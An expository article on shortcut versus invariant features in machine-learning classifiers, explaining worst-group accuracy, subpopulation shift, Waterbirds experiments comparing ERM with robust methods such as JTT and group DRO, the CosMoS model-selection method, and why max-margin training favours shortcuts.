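# Shortcut features, invariant features and why models trained on the same data differ across test subpopulations

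## Groups, features and how accuracy is measured

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Suppose a developer trains one to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape would label these photographs correctly. A rule based on the colour of the ground would also label nearly all of them correctly, but it would fail on a cow at the beach. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs can therefore score about equally on similar new photographs but differ widely in accuracy on particular kinds of picture.

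The usual version of the cow and camel example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which presented it as a thought experiment. Later papers sometimes report it as a finding. For example, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a neural network that researchers had trained on cows and camels. That paper cites *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which has photographs of cows on pasture and on beaches, but no camels.

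In the cow and camel example, the *source distribution* is the population that supplies the training photographs, and the *target distribution* is the population on which someone tests or uses the trained classifier. A *group* is a subpopulation, usually a label combined with some other attribute, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. The background predicts the right label in the *majority groups*, cows on grass and camels on sand, and the wrong label in the *minority groups*, cows on sand and camels on grass. The background is a *shortcut feature* because it predicts the label through a *spurious correlation*, an association that holds in the source but can change in the target. The animal's shape is an *invariant feature*, one whose relation to the label is the same in every distribution under consideration.

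Developers usually train by *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), searching for the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Every example counts equally in this average, so a group that makes up 5% of the photographs has 5% of the weight, and nothing in the objective favours shape over background. A *robust classifier* is one trained to depend less on shortcuts, usually by giving more weight to the examples on which shortcuts fail.

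### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the source and the target as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. A simple formula for accuracy follows. If β_g is the share of group g in the target, and a_g(f) is the accuracy of classifier f on that group, then

$$\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on the target} = \sum_g \beta_g \, a_g(f).$$

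The formula simply counts correct answers group by group. Accuracy on the source uses the same group accuracies, but with the source shares in place of the target shares. The table applies the formula to two imaginary classifiers.

| Group | Share of source | Share of target | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 45% | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| Camels on sand | 45% | 25% | 100% | 95% |
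| Cows on sand | 5% | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Camels on grass | 5% | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| **Whole source** | | | **95%** | **95%** |
| **Whole target** | | | **75%** | **95%** |

Out of 1,000 source photographs, classifier A gets all 900 majority cases and 50 of the 100 minority cases right, for an accuracy of 95%. Classifier B also has an accuracy of 95%, but it gets 95% of both the majority and the minority cases right. A developer who looks only at the average would judge the two equally good. On a target where the four groups are equally common, A's accuracy is 75% and B's is 95%.

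A and B differ in *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy a model has on any group, which is 50% for A and 95% for B. Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest overall accuracy a model can have when the proportions of the groups change, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) explains this in terms of expected loss. Overall accuracy falls to this guaranteed minimum when the target consists entirely of the worst group, an extreme case because few real targets consist of one group.

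Real gaps can be larger than the one in the table. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. On new portraits, the network's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in its worst group, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. They also tested a model on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group. The suspected shortcut was the presence of words such as "never", which the crowd workers who wrote the sentences had used mostly for contradictions.

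### When only the group shares change

The formula lets a developer predict target accuracy from measurements on the source, but only if the accuracy within each group is the same in both. This holds under *subpopulation shift*, where the proportions of the groups change between source and target but each group itself stays the same. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) formally defines this to mean that, within each group, the distribution of inputs for a given label and the distribution of labels for a given input are the same in source and target. The paper also holds the overall share of each label fixed, as the table does (half of the animals are cows in both columns), though the formula works without that condition.

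How far the assumption holds depends on how well the groups are defined. If the group "cows on sand" shows cows on beaches at noon in the source data but cows among dunes at dusk in the target data, its photographs differ between the two even though the group has the same name.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying differences between training and test data, separates subpopulation shift, where both come from the same domains in different proportions, from domain generalization, where the test domains are absent from the training data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* tested domain generalization with images from twenty camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. A classifier's error rate was 19.06% on new images from cameras it had trained on and 41.04% on images from other cameras. Reweighting cannot predict an error rate like the second,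 because the source data contain no examples from the new locations. Yang and colleagues count attributes with no training data as a type of subpopulation shift, so a benchmark labeled "subpopulation shift" may pose either problem.

### Three reasons for low accuracy on a group

One reason is that the shortcut points the wrong way. In the source column of the table, 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on grass. If the animal is too blurred to make out, grass raises the odds of a cow ninefold, and a classifier that learns this has learned something true of the source. Yang and colleagues show where such a lesson enters by splitting the probability of a label y, given an image x, into three factors:

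$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

Here x_core is the content specific to the label, such as the animal, and a is the attribute, such as the background. The middle factor exceeds 1 when the attribute is more common with that label than expected from the core content alone. A spurious correlation inflates this factor in the source data. A classifier that relies on the inflated value assigns a higher probability to the wrong label when given an image of a cow on sand.

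A group can also do badly, even without a shortcut, because it has few training examples. Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA network correctly classified 99.9% of the *training* portraits in its worst group, so it had fitted that group but did not generalise to new faces. They use the rule of thumb that the gap between training and test loss shrinks with the square root of the group's size. CelebA's largest group has 71,629 training portraits and its smallest, blond men, has 1,387, so the gap for blond men would be about seven times as wide. The association between gender and hair colour is also misleading for blond men, so their rarity and the shortcut could each explain low accuracy on this group.

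Finally, the group's cases may be harder to classify. Suppose a blood test sorts patients into a clear class, of whom 5% have a disease, and a doubtful class, of whom 40% do. The most accurate rule is to guess "healthy" for everyone, which is right for 95% of the clear class and 60% of the doubtful one. This rule is 91.5% accurate for a group with 90% of its patients in the clear class, and 77.5% accurate for a group split evenly between the two classes. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for several causal structures and concludes that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that, in linear regression, noise in the inputs also produces gaps between groups, which neither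 more data nor a separate model for each group removes.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, put such explanations into one equation. They split a group's expected error into noise N (the error of the best possible predictor), bias B (how far the model's typical prediction departs from that predictor) and variance V (how much predictions change from one training sample to another). The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

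$$\left| (N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1) \right|.$$

Noise (N) is higher when cases are hard to classify from the available measurements, and variance (V) is higher when examples are scarce. A classifier has high bias (B) if it labels cows on sand as camels whichever sample of photographs it learned from, although an inflexible model can have high B for other reasons. More examples reduce variance, but only new measurements reduce noise. If noise differs between two groups, a model can close the accuracy gap only by using extra information or by making its predictions worse than the best available.

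Many combinations of the terms can produce the same observed gap. In medical imaging, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) adds poor labels as another possible cause. Several of the subclasses with weak performance in that paper have two problems at once, such as hip fractures that are both rare and hard to see. Specialists also disagree about how to classify standard test sets. Sagawa and colleagues treat the sentence task as a case of spurious correlation, whereas Yang and colleagues, who measured the types of shift in twelve datasets, classify it as attribute imbalance, meaning that sentences with negation words are scarce.

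Comparing two classifiers trained on the same data removes part of the ambiguity. Chen, Johansson and Sontag point out that noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels when comparing two models' gaps. The group is also equally rare in both models' training data. If one classifier gets 50% on cows on sand and the other gets 95%, the photographs cannot be inherently hard enough to explain the lower score. The difference must come from what the two models learned, including how well each learns from scarce examples.

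### Spurious, invariant and causal

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises from coincidence or a common cause rather than from one variable affecting the other. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious. In 126 papers the reason was that it fails to generalize, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it; a paper could count more than once. Only 12 papers gave a reason based on causation. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful for prediction. In Bell and Wang's example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other,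 but the correlation is stable, and one could predict tides from moonlight fairly well.

The opposite case, a real causal link that is no basis for a stable prediction, appears in a small model by Arjovsky and colleagues. A feature X₁ causes the outcome Y, and Y causes a second feature X₂:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

X₁ also has variance σ², and σ² differs between environments. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives X₁ a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Predicting Y from both features gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when σ² is 20. ERM uses X₂ because adding it cuts the mean squared error, from 10 to 0.91 when σ² is 10. But if an intervention sets X₂ to a million, the prediction from both features will be far off, while the prediction from X₁ alone will be as good as before.

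An invariant relation does not guarantee constant accuracy either. In the same model, the error of the rule based on X₁ equals σ², so it doubles when σ² goes from 10 to 20. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes the general point that even a truly invariant predictor can have different losses in different environments.

A *causal feature*, one that is a cause of the label, may not be invariant, although it is often assumed to be. Pfohl and colleagues describe "outcome shift", in which the inputs cause the outcome but an unrecorded factor changes the relation from one group to another. For example, a treatment may help patients in two hospitals by different amounts because of a factor neither hospital records. A relation can also be invariant without a clear causal direction. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which holds across experiments although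 it is hard to say which of pressure, volume and temperature causes which.

The direction of causation between a photograph's features and its label is open to dispute. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) models the label as a cause of the image, so an animal's shape is an effect of its being a cow. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a bird's characteristics as causes of its label. Shape can be invariant under either account, but it is a causal feature only under the survey's.

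Definitions of a shortcut vary just as much. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation spurious if it involves a feature irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut appears when a model relies on such a correlation. By this definition, if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that shortcuts do predict labels in the source data.

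In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find no agreed formal definition of a shortcut and propose a comparative one. A feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more when the two conflict. They prove that if some feature always gives the right label, any model with accuracy above zero but below 100% has a shortcut relative to that feature. This definition is too broad to explain gaps between groups, because it would also cover a model whose only errors came from having too few examples. A narrower definition calls a feature a shortcut if its correlation with the label can change between source and target data, which leaves open whether the feature is worth using. Chen, Lee and colleagues define shortcuts in roughly this way and argue for keeping them in some cases. For example, when the animal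 in a photograph is hard to make out, the grass behind it is still evidence.

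## Waterbirds: one classifier wins on majority groups, the other on minority groups

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds, which has the same structure as the imaginary cow and camel example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background alone gives the right label for 95% of the images.

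| Group | Type | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | majority | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | majority | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | minority | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | minority | 56 | 1.2% |

Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a network can lower its average error by predicting "landbird" when an image is ambiguous. Waterbirds on land have both a misleading background and the rarer label.

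In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough minority images to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by their training shares, so the average estimates accuracy on new data from the source distribution. Each group looks much the same in training and testing because the same cut-and-paste procedure produced every image. Waterbirds is therefore close to a pure subpopulation shift, and the weighted-sum formula should predict accuracy on any mixture of the four groups.

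### How to train a robust classifier

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method (JTT) that needs no group labels on the training images. It has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM, but stop early.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies, the "error set".
3. Repeat each image in the error set several times in the training data, and keep one copy of every other image.
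4. Train a second network by ERM on the enlarged data.

Training stops early because a network trained for long enough classifies every training image correctly, which would leave the error set empty. A network stopped early has usually learned the background rule but not the exceptions to it. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

The error set also includes many images on which the shortcut works. The published rates imply that it contains roughly 257 images, of which about 136 are waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds are scarce. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT therefore corrects for the rare label as well as the background, so its advantage over ERM does not isolate the harm done by the shortcut.

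JTT still needs some group labels for choosing the stopping point and the number of copies. Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than the 72.6% of their ERM model. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a validation set of 119 labelled images and 76.0% with half as many.

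Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for minority images after training, so he doesn't need to choose a stopping point. He blurred each training image and checked whether the network's answer changed. It changed for about 70% of the minority images, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. He argues that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule but memorizes minority images one by one, so blurring changes its answers on them more easily. When he used the images whose answers changed to rebalance training, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run.

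Two other methods use labels for the background during training. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces LISA, which trains on blends of two images that have either the same label and different backgrounds, or the same background and different labels. This makes the background a poor guide to the label of the blend.

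### Where the two classifiers change places

In *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, Chen and colleagues compared an ERM classifier with a JTT classifier on each group of Waterbirds.

| Group | ERM | JTT | JTT minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 96.74% | 92.99% | −3.75 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 99.24% | 95.36% | −3.88 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 76.09% | 86.77% | +10.68 |
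| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 76.82% | 87.55% | +10.73 |

ERM is more accurate on both majority groups, and JTT is more accurate on both minority groups. JTT relies less on the background than ERM does, but it still relies on it somewhat, since its accuracy is about 7 points lower on the minority groups than on the majority groups.

Which classifier is better overall depends on the share m of majority images in the target. If the two majority groups count equally, and the two minority groups do too, ERM averages 97.99% on the majority and 76.46% on the minority. JTT averages 94.18% and 87.16%. The two classifiers are equally accurate when

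$$97.99\,m + 76.46\,(1-m) = 94.18\,m + 87.16\,(1-m),$$

which gives

$$m = \frac{10.7}{10.7 + 3.8} \approx 0.74.$$

ERM is more accurate than JTT if more than about 74% of the target's images come from majority groups, and less accurate below that. At 95%, the proportion in the source, ERM's accuracy is 96.9% and JTT's is 93.8%. On an even split, JTT's is 90.7% and ERM's is 87.2%. The threshold barely depends on the mix of groups within the majority or the minority, because JTT is less accurate than ERM by nearly the same amount on both majority groups and more accurate by nearly the same amount on both minority groups.

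Chen and colleagues also report average accuracies of 97.5% for ERM and 94.9% for JTT, but these don't match the group figures, which give 96.3% and 93.2% when weighted by the groups' training shares. The two majority columns were probably swapped in the published table. Switching them back gives 97.5% for ERM, as reported, and 94.4% for JTT, still half a point below the reported average. Other studies support this explanation, because they also found ERM more accurate on landbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, with 99.3% and 96.3% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 99.7% and 93.6% in Kumar's. The crossover is 74% either way, because it gives the two majority groups equal weight.

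Chen and colleagues read the comparison as evidence that the shortcut is the better feature for majority images. The figures are consistent with that, but they compare two training procedures, and a procedure can lower majority accuracy for other reasons. Seo and Han tested two ways of balancing the groups on Waterbirds in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024). One gives more weight to images from small groups, and the other discards images until all groups match the smallest, removing about 95% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was nearly the same, 86.1% with reweighting and 86.5% with discarding, but average accuracy was 95.1% with reweighting and 87.3% with discarding. Most of that difference must come from the lost data, since both methods balance the groups equally. Some of JTT's 3.8-point loss on the majority could likewise be a side effect of the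 training method.

### How much the training recipe matters

The ERM classifier in this comparison is fairly good. Other researchers who trained classifiers by ERM on the same images measured very different worst-group accuracies. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports an average of 74.9% over five runs, while Kumar's single run, published in August 2026, gave 57.3%.

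| Study | ERM, worst group | Robust method | Robust, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard training | 60.0% | group DRO | 76.9% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | group DRO | 84.6% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, one pass through the data | 6.7% | group DRO | 86.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | JTT | 86.7% |
| Yao and colleagues | 63.7% | LISA | 89.2% |
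| Chen and colleagues | 76.1% | JTT | 86.8% |
| Seo and Han | 76.3% | group DRO | 88.0% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | group DRO | 82.2% |
| Kumar | 57.3% | rebalancing with true group labels | 85.8% |

Sagawa and colleagues' three rows show that average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. With standard training, ERM reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. After a single pass through the data, it reached 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on the worst group. At that stage, the network classifies almost every image by its background. With longer training, it also fits the training images whose backgrounds don't match the bird, and some of what it learns from them carries over to new images.

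The crossover depends on how the models are trained. In Kumar's experiment, rebalancing with true group labels lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points on the majority groups and raised it by 20.2 on the minority groups. The same calculation then puts the crossover at about 90%, so the robust model is the better choice for a target with 80% majority images, whereas ERM is better by Chen and colleagues' figures. The 74% crossover applies to one pair of models, so a developer would have to repeat the calculation for any other pair.

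Part of ERM's low minority accuracy comes from how the network turns its scores into labels. Seo and Han took a trained ERM network and multiplied its score for each class by a constant, which makes it predict "waterbird" more often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.6%. With separate constants for each of 20 clusters of similar images, it reached 89.3%, slightly above their group DRO model, without any retraining. They needed group labels on the validation set to choose the constants. Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data can also help, and gave 90.7% in Roder and Schweighofer's runs.

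Reweighting methods need at least a few minority images in the training set. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 of them, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%, and group DRO's was 27.6%. Their own method reached about 92% without those images. It trains a small network to find the bird in each picture, then pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, which creates the missing combinations of bird and background.

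### CosMoS: choosing a classifier for each cluster

If each classifier is better on some groups, a system given each image's group could use the better classifier for that image. The group is unknown when the model is in use, so Chen and colleagues use the classifiers' confidence instead. Their method, CosMoS, takes several trained classifiers and a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

First, CosMoS calibrates the classifiers. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. CosMoS divides each classifier's scores by a constant, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme. It chooses these constants on held-out source data so that all the classifiers have about the same calibration error, which makes their confidence easier to compare.

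Next, it groups the test inputs into clusters of about 50 with similar neural network representations. For every cluster, it computes each classifier's average confidence, which is the average probability the classifier assigns to its predicted label. The classifier with the highest average then labels every input in the cluster. For example, in a cluster of mostly landbirds over lakes, ERM might have an average confidence of 70% because the bird and background point to different labels. If JTT has an average of 85%, CosMoS uses JTT for that cluster.

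Chen and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and MultiNLI, the sentence task that Sagawa and colleagues also used. In MetaShift, models train on images of cats with sofas and beds and dogs with cabinets and beds, and are then tested on cats and dogs with shelves. Since no training image shows a shelf, MetaShift is closer to domain generalization than to subpopulation shift.

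They measured accuracy on many test sets, including mixtures with between 0% and 100% majority images, and averaged the results. They also measured regret, which compares a method on each group with the best single classifier for that group. A regret of −2 means the method is on average 2 points less accurate than choosing the best classifier for each group. Each cell below gives average accuracy in percent, followed by regret in points.

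| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.22 / −5.94 | 79.38 / −16.00 | 81.36 / −0.80 | 82.41 / −3.05 |
| JTT | 90.71 / −2.50 | 84.91 / −9.92 | 80.71 / −1.43 | not tested |
| LISA | 87.22 / −5.94 | 89.88 / −6.00 | not tested | 82.30 / −3.19 |
| Average of the models' scores | 90.36 / −2.81 | 87.15 / −7.89 | 81.98 / −0.22 | 82.56 / −2.87 |
| CosMoS without clusters | 90.36 / −2.81 | 88.07 / −7.03 | 81.93 / −0.26 | 82.56 / −2.87 |
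| CosMoS with clusters | 91.72 / −0.74 | 90.96 / −1.50 | 81.62 / −0.58 | 83.78 / −1.49 |

On the three image datasets, CosMoS with clusters is 1.0 to 1.4 points more accurate than the best single classifier. Its regret is lower than the next best method's by 1.8 points on Waterbirds, 4.5 on CelebA and 1.4 on MetaShift.

The average accuracy in this table weights majority and minority groups equally, because the majority shares of the mixtures average 50%. ERM's 87.22% on Waterbirds, for example, is exactly the mean of its four group accuracies. This weighting favours JTT, since 50% is well below the crossover. ERM would rank above JTT on a target that resembles the source.

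LISA's results on Waterbirds are identical to ERM's on both measures. A copying error seems possible, because Yao and colleagues' LISA model was 25.5 points better than ERM on the worst group.

CosMoS's advantage on Waterbirds comes entirely from clustering. Without clusters, the method is no better than averaging the models' scores and slightly worse than JTT alone. The tie with averaging is to be expected with two models and two classes. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which each model's score for "waterbird" exceeds its score for "landbird". The more confident model is the one whose d is further from zero, and d₁ + d₂ always has the same sign as that d, so choosing the more confident model always gives the same label as averaging the scores. Clustering can change the label because an image can get its label from the model that is less confident about that image but more confident about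 its neighbours.

Cluster size had little effect on average accuracy, which stayed between 91.55% and 91.98% for sizes from 5 to 500. But clustering requires a batch of test inputs, so a system that must label each image as it arrives could not use this version unless it had stored earlier images.

MultiNLI is an exception to the pattern. Even on this measure, ERM is more accurate than JTT, by 81.36% to 80.71%, and it has the smaller regret. Clustering also lowers CosMoS's accuracy slightly, from 81.93% to 81.62%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the clusters not bringing together sentences from the same group. These differences are small, with standard errors of about 0.3 points, so the choice of method makes little difference on MultiNLI.

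Chen and colleagues stress that CosMoS uses no group labels, but the JTT model in their comparison depends on some. Its settings came from Liu and colleagues, who had tuned them on validation data with group labels. To address this, Chen and colleagues had CosMoS choose among six JTT models with different settings. On each Waterbirds subpopulation, the model CosMoS selected most often was the most accurate or nearly so, which suggests that CosMoS could replace group-labelled tuning data.

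### Is confidence a reliable guide?

CosMoS works only if the more confident classifier is usually the more accurate one on a given cluster. Calibration on source data cannot ensure this, because 95% of those images come from majority groups, so a classifier can be well calibrated overall despite large errors on minority groups.

In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (November 2026), Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima measured how large such hidden errors can be. They used prediction sets, where the system returns every label that passes a threshold instead of a single label. The developer sets the threshold so that about 90% of the sets contain the true label. The researchers tested an ERM classifier that used features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Its sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds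 on land.

A simple identity explains how both figures can hold. Let π be the worst group's share of the calibration data, c_w its coverage (the fraction of its sets that contain the true label), and c_r the coverage of all other groups together. If overall coverage is 90%, then

$$0.90 - c_w = (1-\pi)\,(c_r - c_w).$$

Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the calibration data. With coverage for this group (c_w) at 51%, the other groups need only 91% coverage to keep overall coverage at 90%.

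A separate threshold for each group raised coverage of waterbirds on land to 85% without changing the classifier. The problem was also smaller with features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. With those features, the single threshold covered 82% of the worst group.

The result is evidence against assuming that a classifier calibrated on source data has trustworthy confidence in every group. CosMoS requires less than that because it compares two classifiers on the same images. ERM can be overconfident on waterbirds on land as long as JTT is even more confident. Octadion and colleagues did not test that comparison.

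*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that confidence is a reliable guide to accuracy. Jones and colleagues let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low. For an ERM classifier on CelebA, a stricter threshold reduced accuracy on the worst group, which means that its more confident answers there were more often wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Averaging confidence over a cluster does not solve this problem, because it removes random variation between images but not overconfidence they all share. With group DRO models, stricter thresholds improved accuracy in every group. A robust classifier's confidence may therefore be more reliable than that of the ERM classifier CosMoS compares it with.

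Other evidence favours CosMoS. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) studied three models that match images to text and were not trained on Waterbirds. It measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores, and found that changing only the background behind a bird changed this gap. With a threshold meant to accept 80% of images, the acceptance rate for the least accepted group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Although this is a problem for a system that abstains, it helps CosMoS choose between classifiers if ERM also becomes less confident when bird and background disagree, because CosMoS will then tend to pass those images to JTT.

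Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison works often enough on image data. On CelebA, where Jones and colleagues found high confidence misleading, CosMoS with clusters still had a regret of only −1.5. The comparison would fail on any cluster where ERM is both wrong and more confident than the robust classifier, and a developer without labels could not detect the failure.

As a more direct alternative, Octadion and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the background and set a separate threshold for each. Under their main scoring rule, worst-group coverage stayed within 2 points of the result with true groups in 30 of 34 comparisons. Training the classifier requires images with background labels. Separate thresholds also make the sets less informative. With the CLIP features, the average set grew from 0.98 to 1.21 labels, and in a two-class task, a set with both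 labels doesn't help identify the bird.

### When the shortcut is a protected attribute

Chen and colleagues say that nobody should apply CosMoS where the shortcut is a protected attribute, such as race, gender or age. Their CelebA experiment, where CosMoS reduced regret the most, is such a case, because the shortcut for hair colour is gender. The experiment shows that the method can work on photographs of people, but under the researchers' rule, that result doesn't justify using it on people.

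The crossover calculation has the same limit. It counts every error equally, so the shortcut classifier can score higher whenever minority cases are rare enough, no matter how many of them it gets wrong. This may be acceptable for birds on the wrong background, but if the groups are groups of people, a developer may have good reason to reject the shortcut even when it would raise overall accuracy on the target.

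## Two-feature simulations: why training favours the shortcut

The Waterbirds comparisons do not explain why ERM relies on the background at all. A photograph has many features, and nobody knows exactly how well each predicts the label or how easily a network can extract it. In artificial data, a researcher sets these properties and can change them one at a time. Most of the simulations below have a label y of +1 or −1, one invariant feature and one shortcut.

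### When the invariant feature is noisy

In the simplest case, the shortcut adds information, as X₂ did in Arjovsky and colleagues' model. Suppose the invariant feature x_inv equals the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and in the source the shortcut x_sp equals the label plus independent noise of variance 4. The sign of x_inv alone is right for 84.1% of examples. The most accurate rule divides each feature by its noise variance,

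$$\text{predicted label} = \operatorname{sign}\!\left(x_{\text{inv}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,x_{\text{sp}}\right),$$

and is right for 86.8%. With enough data, ERM will find roughly this rule. If the shortcut reverses in the target, so that x_sp equals *minus* the label plus noise, the combined rule is right for only 74.9%, and the invariant feature alone would have been the better choice. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression with many features, in which depending on the shortcut can lower the loss on new data from the source.

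This explanation fails when the invariant feature is reliable. As the noise in x_inv shrinks towards zero, the best rule's weight on x_inv grows without limit and the shortcut stops mattering. A bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, so the background should add nothing, yet networks trained by ERM on Waterbirds still use the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) set out to explain why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

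### A puzzle with four points

The analysis starts with the cow and camel example reduced to four points. The invariant feature equals the label exactly, and the shortcut is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p. The question is what a *max-margin classifier* does with these data. This is the linear classifier that gets every training example right and keeps the nearest example as far as possible from its decision boundary. Equivalently, it has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) for which every example scores at least 1 in the right direction. It is a natural benchmark because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, converges to it when a linear model can separate the classes.

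On the four points, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Any weight on the background raises the scores of the majority examples but lowers those of the minority examples by the same amount, and the lowest score sets the margin. The proportions of majority and minority examples don't matter, so the result holds even if only one training example in a thousand is a cow on sand.

The result is different with real images. Nagarajan and colleagues took handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and converted each image into enough random features for a linear model to separate the classes. They then added a shortcut feature with two values. At test time, the shortcut always indicated the wrong class. The max-margin classifier was less accurate when the shortcut had been more strongly correlated with the class in training.

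To find out why models fail, Nagarajan and colleagues restricted their theory to tasks that ought to be easy. In these tasks, the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in source and target. Within each class, it is independent of the shortcut. The shortcut takes only two values in training, and the model receives the two features separately instead of mixed together. Each condition rules out another explanation for failure, leaving two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

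### Geometric skew

In real data, some examples of a class are harder to classify than others, such as digits that are nearly illegible, and a larger sample contains more of these hard examples. A linear classifier therefore needs larger weights to fit a large sample than a small one, which Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on digits and small photographs. Because the minority groups are small, fitting them alone takes smaller weights than fitting the whole training set, a difference called the *geometric skew*.

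A small example shows the effect. Suppose the hardest majority example in training has an invariant feature of 0.5 in the direction of its label, and the hardest minority example has 2, because the few minority examples happen to include no difficult ones. The shortcut is 1 in size. The classifier's weights must then satisfy

$$0.5\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad\text{(majority)}, \qquad 2\,w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad\text{(minority)}.$$

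Without the shortcut, w_inv must be 2, so the norm is 2. With it, the smallest solution is w_inv = 0.8 and w_sp = 0.6, which has a norm of 1. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the shortcut, even though the invariant feature alone would classify every example correctly.

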